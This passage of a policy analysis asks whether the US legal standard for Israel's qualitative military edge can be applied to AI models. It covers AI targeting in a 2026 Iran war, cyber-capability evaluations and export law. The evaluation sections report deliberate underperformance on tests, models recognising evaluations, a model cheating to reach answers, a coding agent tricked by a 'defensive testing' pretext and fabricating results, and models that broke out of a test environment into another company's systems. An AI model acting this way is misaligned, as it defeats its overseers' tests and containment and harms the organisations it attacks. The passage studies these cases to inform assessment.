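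This definition fits the statute's purpose best but is the hardest to use before a sale. An official reviewing a sale needs to know what the recipient will achieve with equipment it has never had, but the numbers come from combat or realistic exercises, and they change once the enemy adapts. They also combine the effect of the AI with the effects of the airframe, the operator and the enemy's jamming.

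No single measure satisfies the statutory wording. The best available approach would be to choose particular military tasks, estimate Israel's lead time in each to test for superiority, and count the AI agents Israel can run to test for sufficient quantity. Field results would then show whether those were the right tasks.

### How large a lead to aim for

Even once an edge is defined, policymakers must decide how large it should be, and the US has taken two positions on this toward its competitors. According to CNAS's *The Illusion of Controls* (2023), until 2022 the US withheld chips and other technology when they served military purposes or when a sale would impair its ability to keep an advantage. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security advisor, described this as a "sliding scale" under which the US needed to stay "only a couple of generations ahead". He abandoned that approach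 in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), a speech that September, saying that for foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, the US "must maintain as large of a lead as possible".

Sullivan justified the policy by arguing that computing multiplies progress in nearly every other field, including weapons. If so, it is hard to identify any generation of chips that is old enough to sell safely. The Trump administration loosened the policy in January 2026 by approving the sale of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, a decision that Scharre wants reversed.

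Pursuing the largest possible lead could also provoke sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that if a state sought outright dominance in AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, by cyberattack or even by striking data centers, rather than let it succeed. They think this threat already restrains the major powers. Their argument concerns a lead large enough to threaten other states' survival, and Israel's edge over its neighbors has never been close to that large. But when a state's policy is to make its lead "as large as possible", rivals cannot be sure it will stop short of that point.

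A third possible aim is sufficiency, which means having enough capability to defend against whatever others have. Suppose a Gulf state asks to buy last year's model while Israel has this year's. An official who wants to preserve a one-year lead can approve the sale. An official who wants the largest possible lead has to refuse, because any sale that helps the recipient shortens the lead. An official who wants sufficiency has to judge whether Israel could withstand the worst that anyone could do with last year's model, and the age of Israel's own model matters only to the extent that it helps Israel withstand that.

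Under sufficiency, a lead is useful because it buys time. Scharre thinks Washington cannot stop AI capabilities from spreading but might stretch a lead of three months to 18, and so give cybersecurity specialists longer to prepare. Anthropic and OpenAI have done something similar by giving selected defenders early access to models that are good at finding software flaws. The condition can be written as:

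L(c) ≥ D(c)

Here D(c) is the time defenders need to prepare for an attack at capability level c. If defenders get a new ability six months before attackers do, that lead is long enough when a country's power companies take three months to repair the flaws the ability exposes, but too short when the repairs take 18 months.

The QME law mixes these aims. It mainly requires that Israel be able to defeat any credible threat, which is a standard of sufficiency, but it also requires Israel to do so by superior means. The two usually go together for fighter aircraft, but they may not for AI, because a well-prepared defender with an older model could be safer than a poorly prepared one with the newest.

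### From a better model to a stronger force

All of this assumes that better AI makes armed forces stronger, the third of the five conditions a conventional assessment relies on. The evidence for that condition was already mixed for aircraft.

*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026), a preliminary assessment for the RAND Corporation, divides the problem into four competitions: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralized against decentralized command, and cyber offense against cyber defense. It offers little support for trying to preserve an edge through superior equipment.

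The argument about quantity rests on the Lanchester square law, a model of attrition from the First World War. If every unit can fire at every enemy unit, a side's fighting strength is:

strength = quality of each unit × (number of units)²

ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won*, which describes the RAND report, gives the example of 300 superb autonomous jets against 950 cheap drones, where each jet is nine times as lethal as a drone. Multiplying lethality by the square of the number of aircraft gives the jets a strength of 810,000 and the drones 902,500, so the drones win. The RAND report puts the largest advantage in quality that any side can expect against a sophisticated opponent at about nine to one. That was roughly the advantage of the Me 262, Germany's first operational jet fighter, over the American P-51 Mustang, and three times as many Mustangs would have canceled it.

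Cheap autonomous aircraft make such numbers affordable. The report estimates that a Chinese J-20, a modern piloted fighter, costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter would. Fielding three robots for every J-20 would cost about 64% as much as the J-20s, whereas in earlier wars the side that relied on numbers had to outspend its opponent.

The square law is a simplification, since real battles seldom let everyone fire at everyone. Under it, the drones would win, but only about 300 of the 950 would survive. Those losses would be a catastrophe if the aircraft had pilots aboard, and would plainly fail the statutory test of "minimal damages and casualties". They might be acceptable for uncrewed drones, but the drones would still not be "superior" in their "technical characteristics". A force could therefore achieve the statute's aim without the means the statute describes. Israel could also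 lose to neighbors whose drones were all inferior to its own.

The RAND team expects AI to give more help than one might think to forces trying to hide. AI can sort satellite images and radar returns quickly, but it can also direct decoys and false radio traffic. Combining data from many sensors into one picture is a type of problem that no known method solves quickly in every case. And no AI system, however intelligent, can analyze information it does not have. For that reason, the team expects that headquarters and forward units will still know different things and officers will still have to delegate. The team is more hopeful for defenders in cyber conflict, who could use AI to write software with fewer flaws, although their AI systems would also become targets.

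Goldman and Grossman (2026), in *From Data to Victory*, go further and argue that armed forces do not need the best model. Goldman is a strategist at the US National Security Agency and Grossman directs a data science center at the University of Chicago. They want armed forces to compete for "analytic superiority", which is an advantage in collecting data, building models from it and using them in military systems, while preventing an adversary from doing the same. They value a "good enough" model that an operational unit uses over a better one in a laboratory. Few of the causes of failure they list concern the model's quality. The data may be poor or missing when the unit needs it, the computers may be inadequate, the handover to operators may be incomplete, or there may be too little training.

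Their evidence for "good enough" includes a case from spring 2026, when smaller, specialized models found some of the serious software flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had found. This case gives the claim only limited support, because matching some of Mythos's results doesn't show that a weaker model could have found all of the flaws, or found them first, and being first may decide the outcome of a cyberattack. The claim is more persuasive for narrow tasks that a small model can do, such as steering a drone toward a tank.

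### Adoption capacity

According to the political scientist Michael Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory, as Steckler summarizes it, how fast armed forces take up a technology depends on how much money it requires and how far they must reorganize to use it. A state that can pay but cannot reorganize will fall behind one that can do both, no matter who invented the technology. This gives reason to doubt Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world", which Horowitz quotes near the start of *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018).

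Scharre's example is the aircraft carrier. Britain was the first to innovate with carriers and had some of the world's most advanced aircraft, but it put its air force in charge of naval aviation instead of its navy. By the Second World War, Japan and the United States had overtaken it.

Adoption can turn a lead into a deficit by simple arithmetic:

lead in the field = L(c) + follower's adoption time − leader's adoption time

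Israel could receive a model from its supplier 12 months before a neighbor gets an equal one and still put it to use later. If Israel's forces needed 36 months to field the model and the neighbor's needed 18, the neighbor would field its model six months before Israel did (12 + 18 = 30 months, against 36). These numbers are invented, but long delays are normal. Ruzic puts the usual time from concept to deployment in Western defense programs at five to ten years, while the Lancet's makers respond to complaints from the front within weeks.

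Steckler, a former US Army aviation officer, groups the obstacles to adoption under eight headings, including technical limits, military culture, industrial capacity and testing. A case from army aviation shows how much organization matters. In Iraq, from 2006, an army task force paired Apache helicopters with drones and kept adjusting its methods. Its commander said that mission success rose from 80% to as much as 95%. In 2014 the army began experimenting with Apaches and Shadow drones under one command, but only as a stopgap for a scout helicopter it was retiring. It treated the drones as extra eyes for helicopter pilots and chose the aging Shadow because it was familiar. Some units deployed without their Shadows, yet the program lasted until 2025. It failed partly because of the Shadow's age, but also because the army chose the Shadow and kept it.

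Ruzic contrasts Western procurement, which is meant to eliminate risk before a weapon reaches the troops, with Russia's habit of testing in combat and China's attempt to combine advanced technology with speed. Ukraine's wartime system can move commercial technology into combat within weeks, but only because the country's survival is at stake. Ruzic concludes that the American gap is institutional, not technological. Russia's Lancet drone is partial evidence against this conclusion, because Russian engineers adapted quickly but still depended on smuggled Nvidia processors.

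The broadest evidence for putting methods above equipment is the scholar Stephen Biddle's study of land wars from 1956 to 1992, which Scharre cites. The average gap in technology between the two sides was less than three years, so something else must usually have decided who won. But wars between near equals cannot show what a large gap would do. Scharre also credits stealth and precision weapons with the rapid defeats of Iraq in 1991 and 2003, when the gap was wide. Together, these findings suggest that a very large lead in equipment is harder to waste than a small one.

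A neighbor that buys the same model as Israel may gain much less from it if its armed forces are less able to adopt it, so the sale may do less harm to Israel's QME than a comparison of models would suggest. But to account for adoption capacity, officials would have to judge the recipient's officers, data and procurement habits, which the statute's reference to "technical characteristics" hardly covers. They would also be relying on a weakness that the recipient could correct without an American license, by reforming its armed forces.

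### What AI did in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. In the first 24 hours they struck more than 1,000 targets, including the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei (O'Connor 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). The Americans planned their strikes with Palantir's Maven Smart System, software that brings intelligence from many sources together on one screen. Senior officials said it helped identify the most important targets and choose weapons for them (Klare 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, told reporters that AI tools cut tasks that took hours or days to seconds, while humans made the final decisions (DefenseScoop).

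Maven had long relied on computer vision, an older kind of AI that recognizes objects in images. Steckler cites an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency who said staff could process fewer than 100 targets a day without AI, 1,000 with computer vision, and 5,000 after Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model, was added.

These figures give a rough idea of how much each kind of AI mattered. American forces struck about 13,000 targets in 38 days, or 342 a day. That is well above what staff could reportedly process by hand, so computer vision probably made the campaign faster. But it is only about a third of what they could process with computer vision alone, so the fivefold gain in processing did not bring anything close to a fivefold gain in strikes. On an average day, the supply of aircraft and munitions, or of targets worth hitting, seems to have limited the campaign more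 than the speed of the software. The comparison is inexact because "processing" a target may involve several steps and does not always end in a strike. Claude may also have helped in ways that the number of strikes does not capture, such as redirecting aircraft in flight.

Aircraft and intelligence did things no model could have done. Conventional American airpower controlled the sky, Israel's F-35s got through Iran's defenses by Eshel's account, and planes and missiles did the damage. Intelligence services supplied the information that Maven sorted, and Maven's speed did not help when that information was wrong. On the first day, a strike hit a girls' school in Minab. Counts of the dead range from 156 to at least 175. Press reports blamed outdated intelligence, and O'Connor also blames ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. People made such mistakes long before AI, as Breaking Defense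 points out, but a faster process leaves them less time to notice.

There is some evidence that AI also reduced American losses. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads the Air Force's special operations command, said that one AI tool had "saved a lot of aircraft" (Seck, 2026, *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury*). If he is right, this is directly relevant to the statute's reference to "minimal damages", but one commander's praise is weak evidence.

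Iran, with much weaker forces, did considerable damage in return. By the count in Foreign Affairs, it launched more than 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones by 8 April, destroyed or damaged at least eight American aircraft, and killed seven American service members. Scanlon (2026) reported in *Iranian strikes target the infrastructure behind US airpower* that Iran hit radars, satellite communications and aircraft at bases in five Gulf states. The US could end up firing a $4 million Patriot interceptor at a drone that cost about $35,000, and it used roughly half its Patriots. Scharre presents this as proof that drones and AI are leveling the old advantages. The war is strong evidence for that claim about drones but much weaker evidence about AI. Iran succeeded by using cheap weapons in large numbers, which does not show that it had AI to match Maven.

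Steckler concludes that AI greatly increased the speed and scale of the strikes but did not bring strategic success. By July, Cooper was reportedly telling Washington that the target list was "mostly exhausted". In late November, Iran was still attacking American forces and keeping most tankers out of the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory.

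The QME law protects Israel's ability to defeat a conventional threat. A state can have that ability without being able to impose its political will on an enemy, so a defender of the standard could argue that it was never meant to guarantee victory in a war of choice. This distinction is fair, but it only partly defends the condition, because Iran's missiles and drones were a conventional threat, and nine months of superior aircraft, intelligence and AI had not ended it.

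Isolating AI's contribution would require comparing similar operations with and without it, and counting hits, losses and civilian deaths instead of targets processed. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that armed forces that do not check the effects of their AI tools cannot know whether the tools are improving anything. Shabibi (2026) attempted such a check in *Maven's dawn*, which covers Maven's early use in Somalia, and found that civilian harm increased after AI entered American targeting there, with no evidence that AI had reduced harm. The timing does not prove that AI caused the increase, because other things about the campaign may also have changed.

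## Finding out what an AI model can do

The second of the five conditions is that officials know how an item performs and that its performance changes slowly. A fighter's radar nearly meets this condition. The maker can state how far away the radar can detect a target of a given size, and engineers can use that figure to calculate the range for other targets. Detection range varies with the fourth root of the target's radar cross-section, a measure of how strongly it reflects radar. A radar that detects one aircraft at 100 kilometers will therefore detect an aircraft with a sixteenth of the cross-section at 50 kilometers. Jamming and terrain complicate the calculation, but engineers can allow for them.

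Testers have to run an AI model to find out what it can do, and the result depends on the prompt (the instructions it receives), its tools, any further training and its computing time. If the model fails, that shows only that it fails under those conditions. A genuine success shows that it can do at least that much, so a test result is normally a lower bound on the model's abilities.

Much of the published testing that bears on national advantage comes from two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US Commerce Department.

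### The elicitation gap

Capability elicitation is the work of getting a model to show the most it can do. The elicitation gap is whatever that work has left undiscovered:

elicitation gap = the most the model can be made to do − what the test showed

Nobody can observe the most an AI model can do. Testers discover part of the gap between that limit and their own results only when someone gets more out of the same model by trying harder or using a different method. Recent evaluations include several such comparisons.

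The wording of a prompt can change a model's test scores. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored between 95.5% and 98.6% on three sets of competition mathematics problems when given a prompt from Z.ai. The prompt asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score, and contains no mathematics. Without it, scores were 5–10% lower.

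The software around a model also affects how well it performs. An agent needs a program, called a scaffold, that runs its commands and returns the results. On SWE-Bench Verified, which tests whether a model can repair faults in real software, CAISI tends to get lower scores than other evaluators. CAISI thinks this is probably because prompts, scaffolds and token limits differ between evaluators.

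A refusal can also look like inability. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, on hacking tasks. The model refused some of them, mainly in reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its original code), but complied after the testers asked again a few times.

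Hostile users also find out what a model can do, and they have more motivation than evaluators. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators told a commercial coding agent that it was doing defensive testing, and built unsophisticated, largely open-source software around it. The agent then did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work against about thirty organizations. It also invented some results, so the operators had to check its output by hand, and only a few intrusions succeeded.

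Further training produced the biggest gain. In early July 2026, CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build working attacks on software. Its successor, GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released on 14 August, scored 54.4% on the same test, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*. The two share a base model, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, so the improvement came from additional training alone. Z.ai and CAISI may have allowed different amounts of effort, which would distort the comparison. But Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

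The weights of GLM-5.2 were public from June, so any organization with enough compute, data and skill could have attempted the same training. An official who relied on the July score would have missed more than half of the capability the model could reach by August. Few buyers have Z.ai's expertise, but officials assessing a QME have to consider those that do.

Scores can also overstate what a model can do. Irregular, a security testing company, found that GLM-5.3 broke instructions and cheated to reach some correct answers (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). A public test's questions may also have been in a model's training data. A score is a lower bound on the model's capability only if the tester has ruled out both cheating and earlier exposure to the questions.

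### What $100,000 found in HAWK

HAWK was a candidate for a US standard on digital signatures, which prove that a message or software update comes from the claimed sender. Its designers meant it to withstand future quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026 Anthropic announced in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. This cuts an attacker's work by far more than half, for example from 2^128 steps to 2^64 for a 128-bit key. HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after the announcement.

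The HAWK search took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs. UK AISI puts the cost of one long run of a simulated network attack at roughly $85 with either of two earlier Anthropic models, so the same money would pay for nearly 1,200 such runs.

Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in April, and CAISI's July assessment reports that it scored 57.2% on ExploitBench and 65.6% on a set of hacking puzzles. Nobody could have predicted from those scores that the model could find the weakness in HAWK. Test designers mostly choose problems with known solutions so that they can mark the answers, and nobody had a solution to this one. People learned of the ability only after someone chose HAWK as a target and paid for the search.

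A defense ministry can easily afford $100,000, so an assessor could run some searches of this kind, but choosing which ones to run is difficult. Israel's forces and those of its neighbors depend on a great many ciphers, radios and control systems, and a search that finds nothing may have stopped too soon. The buyer needs to succeed against only one system, and may know better than the assessor which one to target.

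### The joint evaluation of Kimi K3

The closest thing to a published assessment of an AI edge concerns the supplier's lead over China rather than Israel's over its neighbors. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, before anyone could download the model.

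Their first test was Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench, which uses 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each, the model receives a flawed version of V8 and the patch that repairs it, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can (code that takes advantage of the flaw). Sixteen markers record how far it gets, from triggering a crash, through reading and writing memory it should not reach, to arbitrary code execution, where an attacker can run any program on the target. The score is the share of all available markers that the model reaches.

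The second test was The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network of about 20 computers in four sections. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and has to do the rest alone. It gets ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens.

| Measure | Kimi K3 | Leading closed US models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 76% on average |
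| Tasks ending in arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached on the network | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 and 7 for the two best |

*China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives the US average on ExploitBench and notes that the institutes did not name the US models. GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model until then, scored 24% on ExploitBench and reached step 11 on average.

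Kimi K3 trailed the American models on every measure, but the size of the gap varied. On ExploitBench it had about two-fifths of the American score and never achieved the one result that gives an attacker full control. On the simulated network it got 60% as far as the American models. That percentage means little because, as TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* points out, later steps require longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, but Kimi K3 did complete the whole attack once.

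That single success deserves attention because an attacker can try again. If the model succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, then:

chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success and twenty give 88%. But the 10% estimate comes from one success in ten attempts, and a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3% to 45%. The simulation was also easier to attack than a real target, because it had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route that its designers had deliberately left open. In a guarded network, an attacker who failed once might not get another attempt. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended systems by itself once someone directs it and gives it initial access.

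The evaluation's caveats about safeguards matter especially for a comparison between countries. The institutes tested the US models without their system-level safeguards, which are filters outside the model that block dangerous requests. This was the right way to measure the most the models can do, but the versions on public sale have these filters, so ordinary customers do not get the capability shown in the right-hand column. If Israel's edge rested on a closed American model, the relevant score would be for the version the supplier let Israel use. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting either kind of attack.

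The other caveat is that the institutes based Kimi K3's overall cyber score on ExploitBench alone, because the way the company hosted the model limited which tests they could run. Every other model's score drew on more tasks and more kinds of hacking. Kimi K3's score therefore has a wider margin of error and may also be too low. GLM-5.3 scored slightly higher than Anthropic's Mythos 5 on CyberGym, a test of finding flaws (84.5% against 83.8%), but much lower on ExploitBench (54.4% against 78.0%). If Kimi K3 has a similar profile, a score based only on exploits understates its overall cyber ability.

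### Comparing one year with the next

The QME statute requires an assessment that lets officials compare data across years. The beginnings of a similar data series exist for AI. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models. CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says the center's tasks include assessing "the capabilities of U.S. and adversary AI systems".

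The first evaluation, in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, as Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* reports. More followed, with different tests of hacking ability:

| Published | Chinese model | Cyber tests with reported scores |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | CVE-Bench, Cybench |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | CTF-Archive-Diamond |
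| 8 July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | ExploitBench, CTF-Archive-Diamond |
| 23 July 2026 | Kimi K3 | ExploitBench, The Last Ones |

On Cybench, CAISI scored Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking at 40.0% and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 73.5%. Eight months later, Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench. The two Kimi scores don't show whether Moonshot's models improved, because ExploitBench is much harder. Testers have to switch to harder tests as models master the old ones. By May 2026, for example, GPT-5.5 was scoring 100% on one of the mathematics test sets.

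CAISI deals with this by borrowing a method from school examinations, item response theory. It gives each model i an ability θ_i and each task j a difficulty δ_j, and assumes that the chance of success depends only on the difference:

p_ij = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_i − δ_j))

A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. Two models that took different tests can go on the same scale if a third model took both, because its results show how much harder one test is than the other. The July assessment of GLM-5.2 still used old results from CVE-Bench and Cybench to link models in this way.

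In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) scored the model at 800 points and GPT-5.5 at 1,260, on a scale where every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5's lead of 460 points multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

Even on a common scale, the measured gap between models depends on which tests are included. DeepSeek's V4 Pro matched American models about two months old on the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, but on CAISI's benchmarks it matched GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI's estimate is more credible because it fixed its list of tests before seeing the results and included two whose questions are not public. UK AISI tested only hacking, and found that V4 Pro matched a model released five months earlier on short tasks but fell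 below one released seven months earlier on the simulated network. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives the lag in its title for GLM-5.3. These estimates differ, but they agree on the order of magnitude, unlike the force scores that analysts give to tanks and aircraft.

There are also smaller inconsistencies between assessments. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, with a margin of 0.9 points, in the assessment of 8 July and 24% in the Kimi K3 assessment two weeks later. Neither document explains the difference, which could be due to a different token limit or scaffold. About three points would not matter to most readers, but an official checking whether an edge was slowly eroding over ten sales would need to know whether the model or the test had changed.

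Continuity in test results also depends on the institution that produces them. Khanna (2026), a member of Congress, complained to the Commerce Department in August that CAISI no longer published its results on how far Chinese models repeat Communist Party messages. Even when CAISI did publish them, the scores in its Kimi K2 Thinking evaluation were not directly comparable with those from three months earlier, because it had expanded the set of questions. The center was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, and its initials have since changed again, to CAISSI, on NIST's website. UK AISI has taken more care to keep its results comparable, keeping 70 of its 96 short tasks as a fixed subset so that it could compare new models with old ones.

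The statute requires only that an assessment "facilitate" comparison, and a common scale with a fixed core of tasks does that. But CAISI's evaluation series is only fifteen months old, and CAISI built it to compare the United States with China. None of these evaluations measured what Israel's forces or those of its neighbors can do with a model.

### Models that recognize a test

Unlike a radar, an AI model might perform worse because it is being tested. Deliberate underperformance on a test is called sandbagging, and it can come about in two ways. A developer could train a model to do badly on certain subjects unless the user supplies a password. Or the model could underperform without anyone intending it, for example because it has learned that showing dangerous skill leads to restrictions.

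The second way requires evaluation awareness, the ability to recognize that a situation is a test. The UK institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, found that several Chinese models also recognized safety tests and could change their answers, according to MEXC's *Can AI Safety Tests Be Trusted After Kimi Scores 60% Awareness?* (2026).

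Both findings concern tests of behavior, where the incentive is to look well behaved, and neither shows that a model hid an ability. A model may suspect that it is being tested and still do its best at the task. But given the 96% figure, evaluators can no longer assume that a model treats a test like any other job. This adds a possible error to capability scores that more attempts will not reduce, because a model that performs below its ability may do so every time.

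Testers who hold a model's weights can train it on examples of good answers and see whether its score jumps, which would suggest that it already had the ability. A foreign assessor with only paid access over the internet usually cannot do this. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in November that the behavior and security of Chinese models "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect".

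### Models that outsiders cannot test

All these evaluations cover released models, which often do not include the strongest ones. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. A foreign government outside that group knew of the model but could not have tested it. If a company does not announce a model, a rival's assessors may not know it exists.

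Armed forces can also take a published model, train it on classified data, connect it to their own sensors and never show anyone the result. The House committee's report has an annex on Z.ai and the cyber branch of the Chinese armed forces, and another annex that is classified. A secretly retrained model is harder to detect than a secret aircraft, because the model is a file on computers that look like any others, while the aircraft needs a factory, a runway and test flights, which satellites can photograph.

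In an American sale, this problem mostly affects the baseline. The supplier can test the model it is selling as thoroughly as it likes, but it cannot test the model the buyer already has, so it cannot say how much the sale would add to the buyer's capabilities.

### How exact the assessment has to be

Officials who approve weapons sales also face considerable uncertainty. Armed forces keep some radar modes for wartime so that opponents cannot record them. Analysts chose the quality scores in methods such as WEI/WUV. Eshel's complaint that an edge is "difficult to assess" was about aircraft. Aircraft also have something like an elicitation gap, since the same aircraft can do more with extra fuel tanks or a better pilot. If the law lets officials approve weapons sales despite this uncertainty, it would be unfair to demand certainty about AI.

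A comparison can also be sound when both measurements are too low:

true difference = measured difference + (leader's elicitation gap − follower's elicitation gap)

If testers miss about as much of what each model can do, the difference between the models' scores is still accurate. On ExploitBench, the leading American models were 44 points ahead of Kimi K3. Kimi K3 could have been their equal only if the testers had missed 44 points more in it than in them. Even the extra training that turned GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3 added only 30 to 33 points, so it was safe to conclude in July 2026 that American models were better at building exploits. It would have been less safe to conclude that Anthropic's Opus 4.8 was better than GLM-5.2. Opus 4.8 led by 17 points, and GLM-5.3 passed its score within six weeks.

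The gaps are probably not quite equal. UK AISI says it did no special elicitation on the open-weight models and so probably underestimated them slightly, which would make the measured lead a little too large. But when it raised its token limit from 2.5 million per attempt to 50 million per task and used all 96 tasks instead of 70, each open model still matched the same closed models.

Officials could build on this by giving every model the same effort budget of tokens, attempts, tools and hours of expert work, and stating that budget with the result. Another team can check a claim such as "This model cannot complete the attack in ten attempts at $85 each." Repeating the tests would narrow the statistical error. UK AISI has released a tool that keeps running a test where the results are uncertain and stops where they are stable. A few expensive HAWK-style searches, on targets that Israel chooses,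 could supplement the standard tests.

Unlike counting aircraft, such searches carry the risk that a model will break out of its test environment. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that in July 2026 several OpenAI models were running with reduced safeguards in a test environment the company believed was isolated. The models found an unknown vulnerability and got into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Assessors therefore need to be able to contain a model while they test the limits of what it can do.

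These methods are good enough to rank models when the difference is large. They are much weaker for judging sufficiency, meaning whether Israel could withstand the worst that a buyer might do. Testing errors can cancel out when models are compared with each other, but not when an official has to estimate the worst case. That estimate requires an upper limit on what a model can do, and tests establish only a lower limit.

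The other half of the condition, that performance changes slowly, is more clearly unmet. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which Woodward and Rogoyski cite, found that in the eighteen months to early 2026 the best public models went from making almost no progress on a simulated corporate attack to completing more than half of it. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in two of ten attempts that spring, according to Digital Today, and by July the two best models were finishing it in six and seven of ten. Both changes happened in much less time than the four years between the QME reports due to Congress.

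More frequent testing would help before a sale but not after it. A fighter jet performs roughly as officials assessed it until the supplier agrees to an upgrade, but a buyer with a model's weights can train the model further and give it better prompts and tools without anyone's permission. Officials could therefore certify only what the model did during testing, with a stated amount of effort, and would have to estimate how much more a determined buyer could get out of it later.

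## Which AI chips and models count as military

Officials have to make a QME determination only for defense articles and defense services. A Sidewinder missile is clearly a defense article. The same GB300 chip can train an Arabic chatbot or pick targets for an air force, and American law treats it as a dual-use item, meaning one with civilian and military uses, rather than a defense article.

### Two laws and two departments

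As codified, the Arms Export Control Act requires the determination for any certification of defense articles or services "under this section" for a Middle Eastern country other than Israel. The section covers both sales between governments and exports that companies make under a State Department license. In both cases, officials must certify major defense equipment worth $14 million or more and other defense articles or services worth $50 million or more.

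The most advanced AI chips are exempt from certification because the government does not classify them as defense articles. Price would not exempt a large order, since 35,000 chips would reach the lower threshold at $400 each, and the most advanced ones cost tens of thousands of dollars each.

The State Department's arms regulations, as reproduced by Stony Brook University, let the department designate an item as a defense article if it meets the criteria of the US Munitions List or performs as well as something on the list. The department must also add an item if it provides "a critical military or intelligence advantage" that warrants control. According to a note in the regulations on the eCFR, the government's online code of rules, the intended use of an item after export "by itself, is not a factor" in deciding whether the rules cover it. A program that a contractor wrote to pick targets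 would therefore probably be a defense article even if a university bought it, and a general-purpose chip does not become one just because an army buys it.

The Commerce Department licenses dual-use items under a different statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. A Commerce license requires no finding about Israel because it is not a certification under the arms act. The department's control list has entries for advanced chips and model weights. In June 2026, eCFR's *Regional stability* still showed a worldwide license requirement for the listed weights. But that requirement came from the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, and Commerce announced four months later that it would not enforce the rule's new requirements, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*.

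The gap is a little narrower than the two statutes suggest. Under the same Commerce regulation, officials reviewing several kinds of license application must consider whether an export could strengthen a country's armed forces enough to "alter or destabilize a region's military balance". This test is close to the one for a QME determination, and it covers advanced chips, although they also have their own licensing policies. But officials may approve an export that changes the balance if the change suits American foreign policy, and the regulation does not require a finding for Congress.

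Commerce also has a temporary category for new technologies that no entry covers yet. If the Defense and State Departments agree, Commerce can use it for items that give the United States "at least a significant military or intelligence advantage". The classification lapses after a year unless Commerce extends it or classifies the item permanently. A government worried about a particular model could use this category while it decided which department should control the model.

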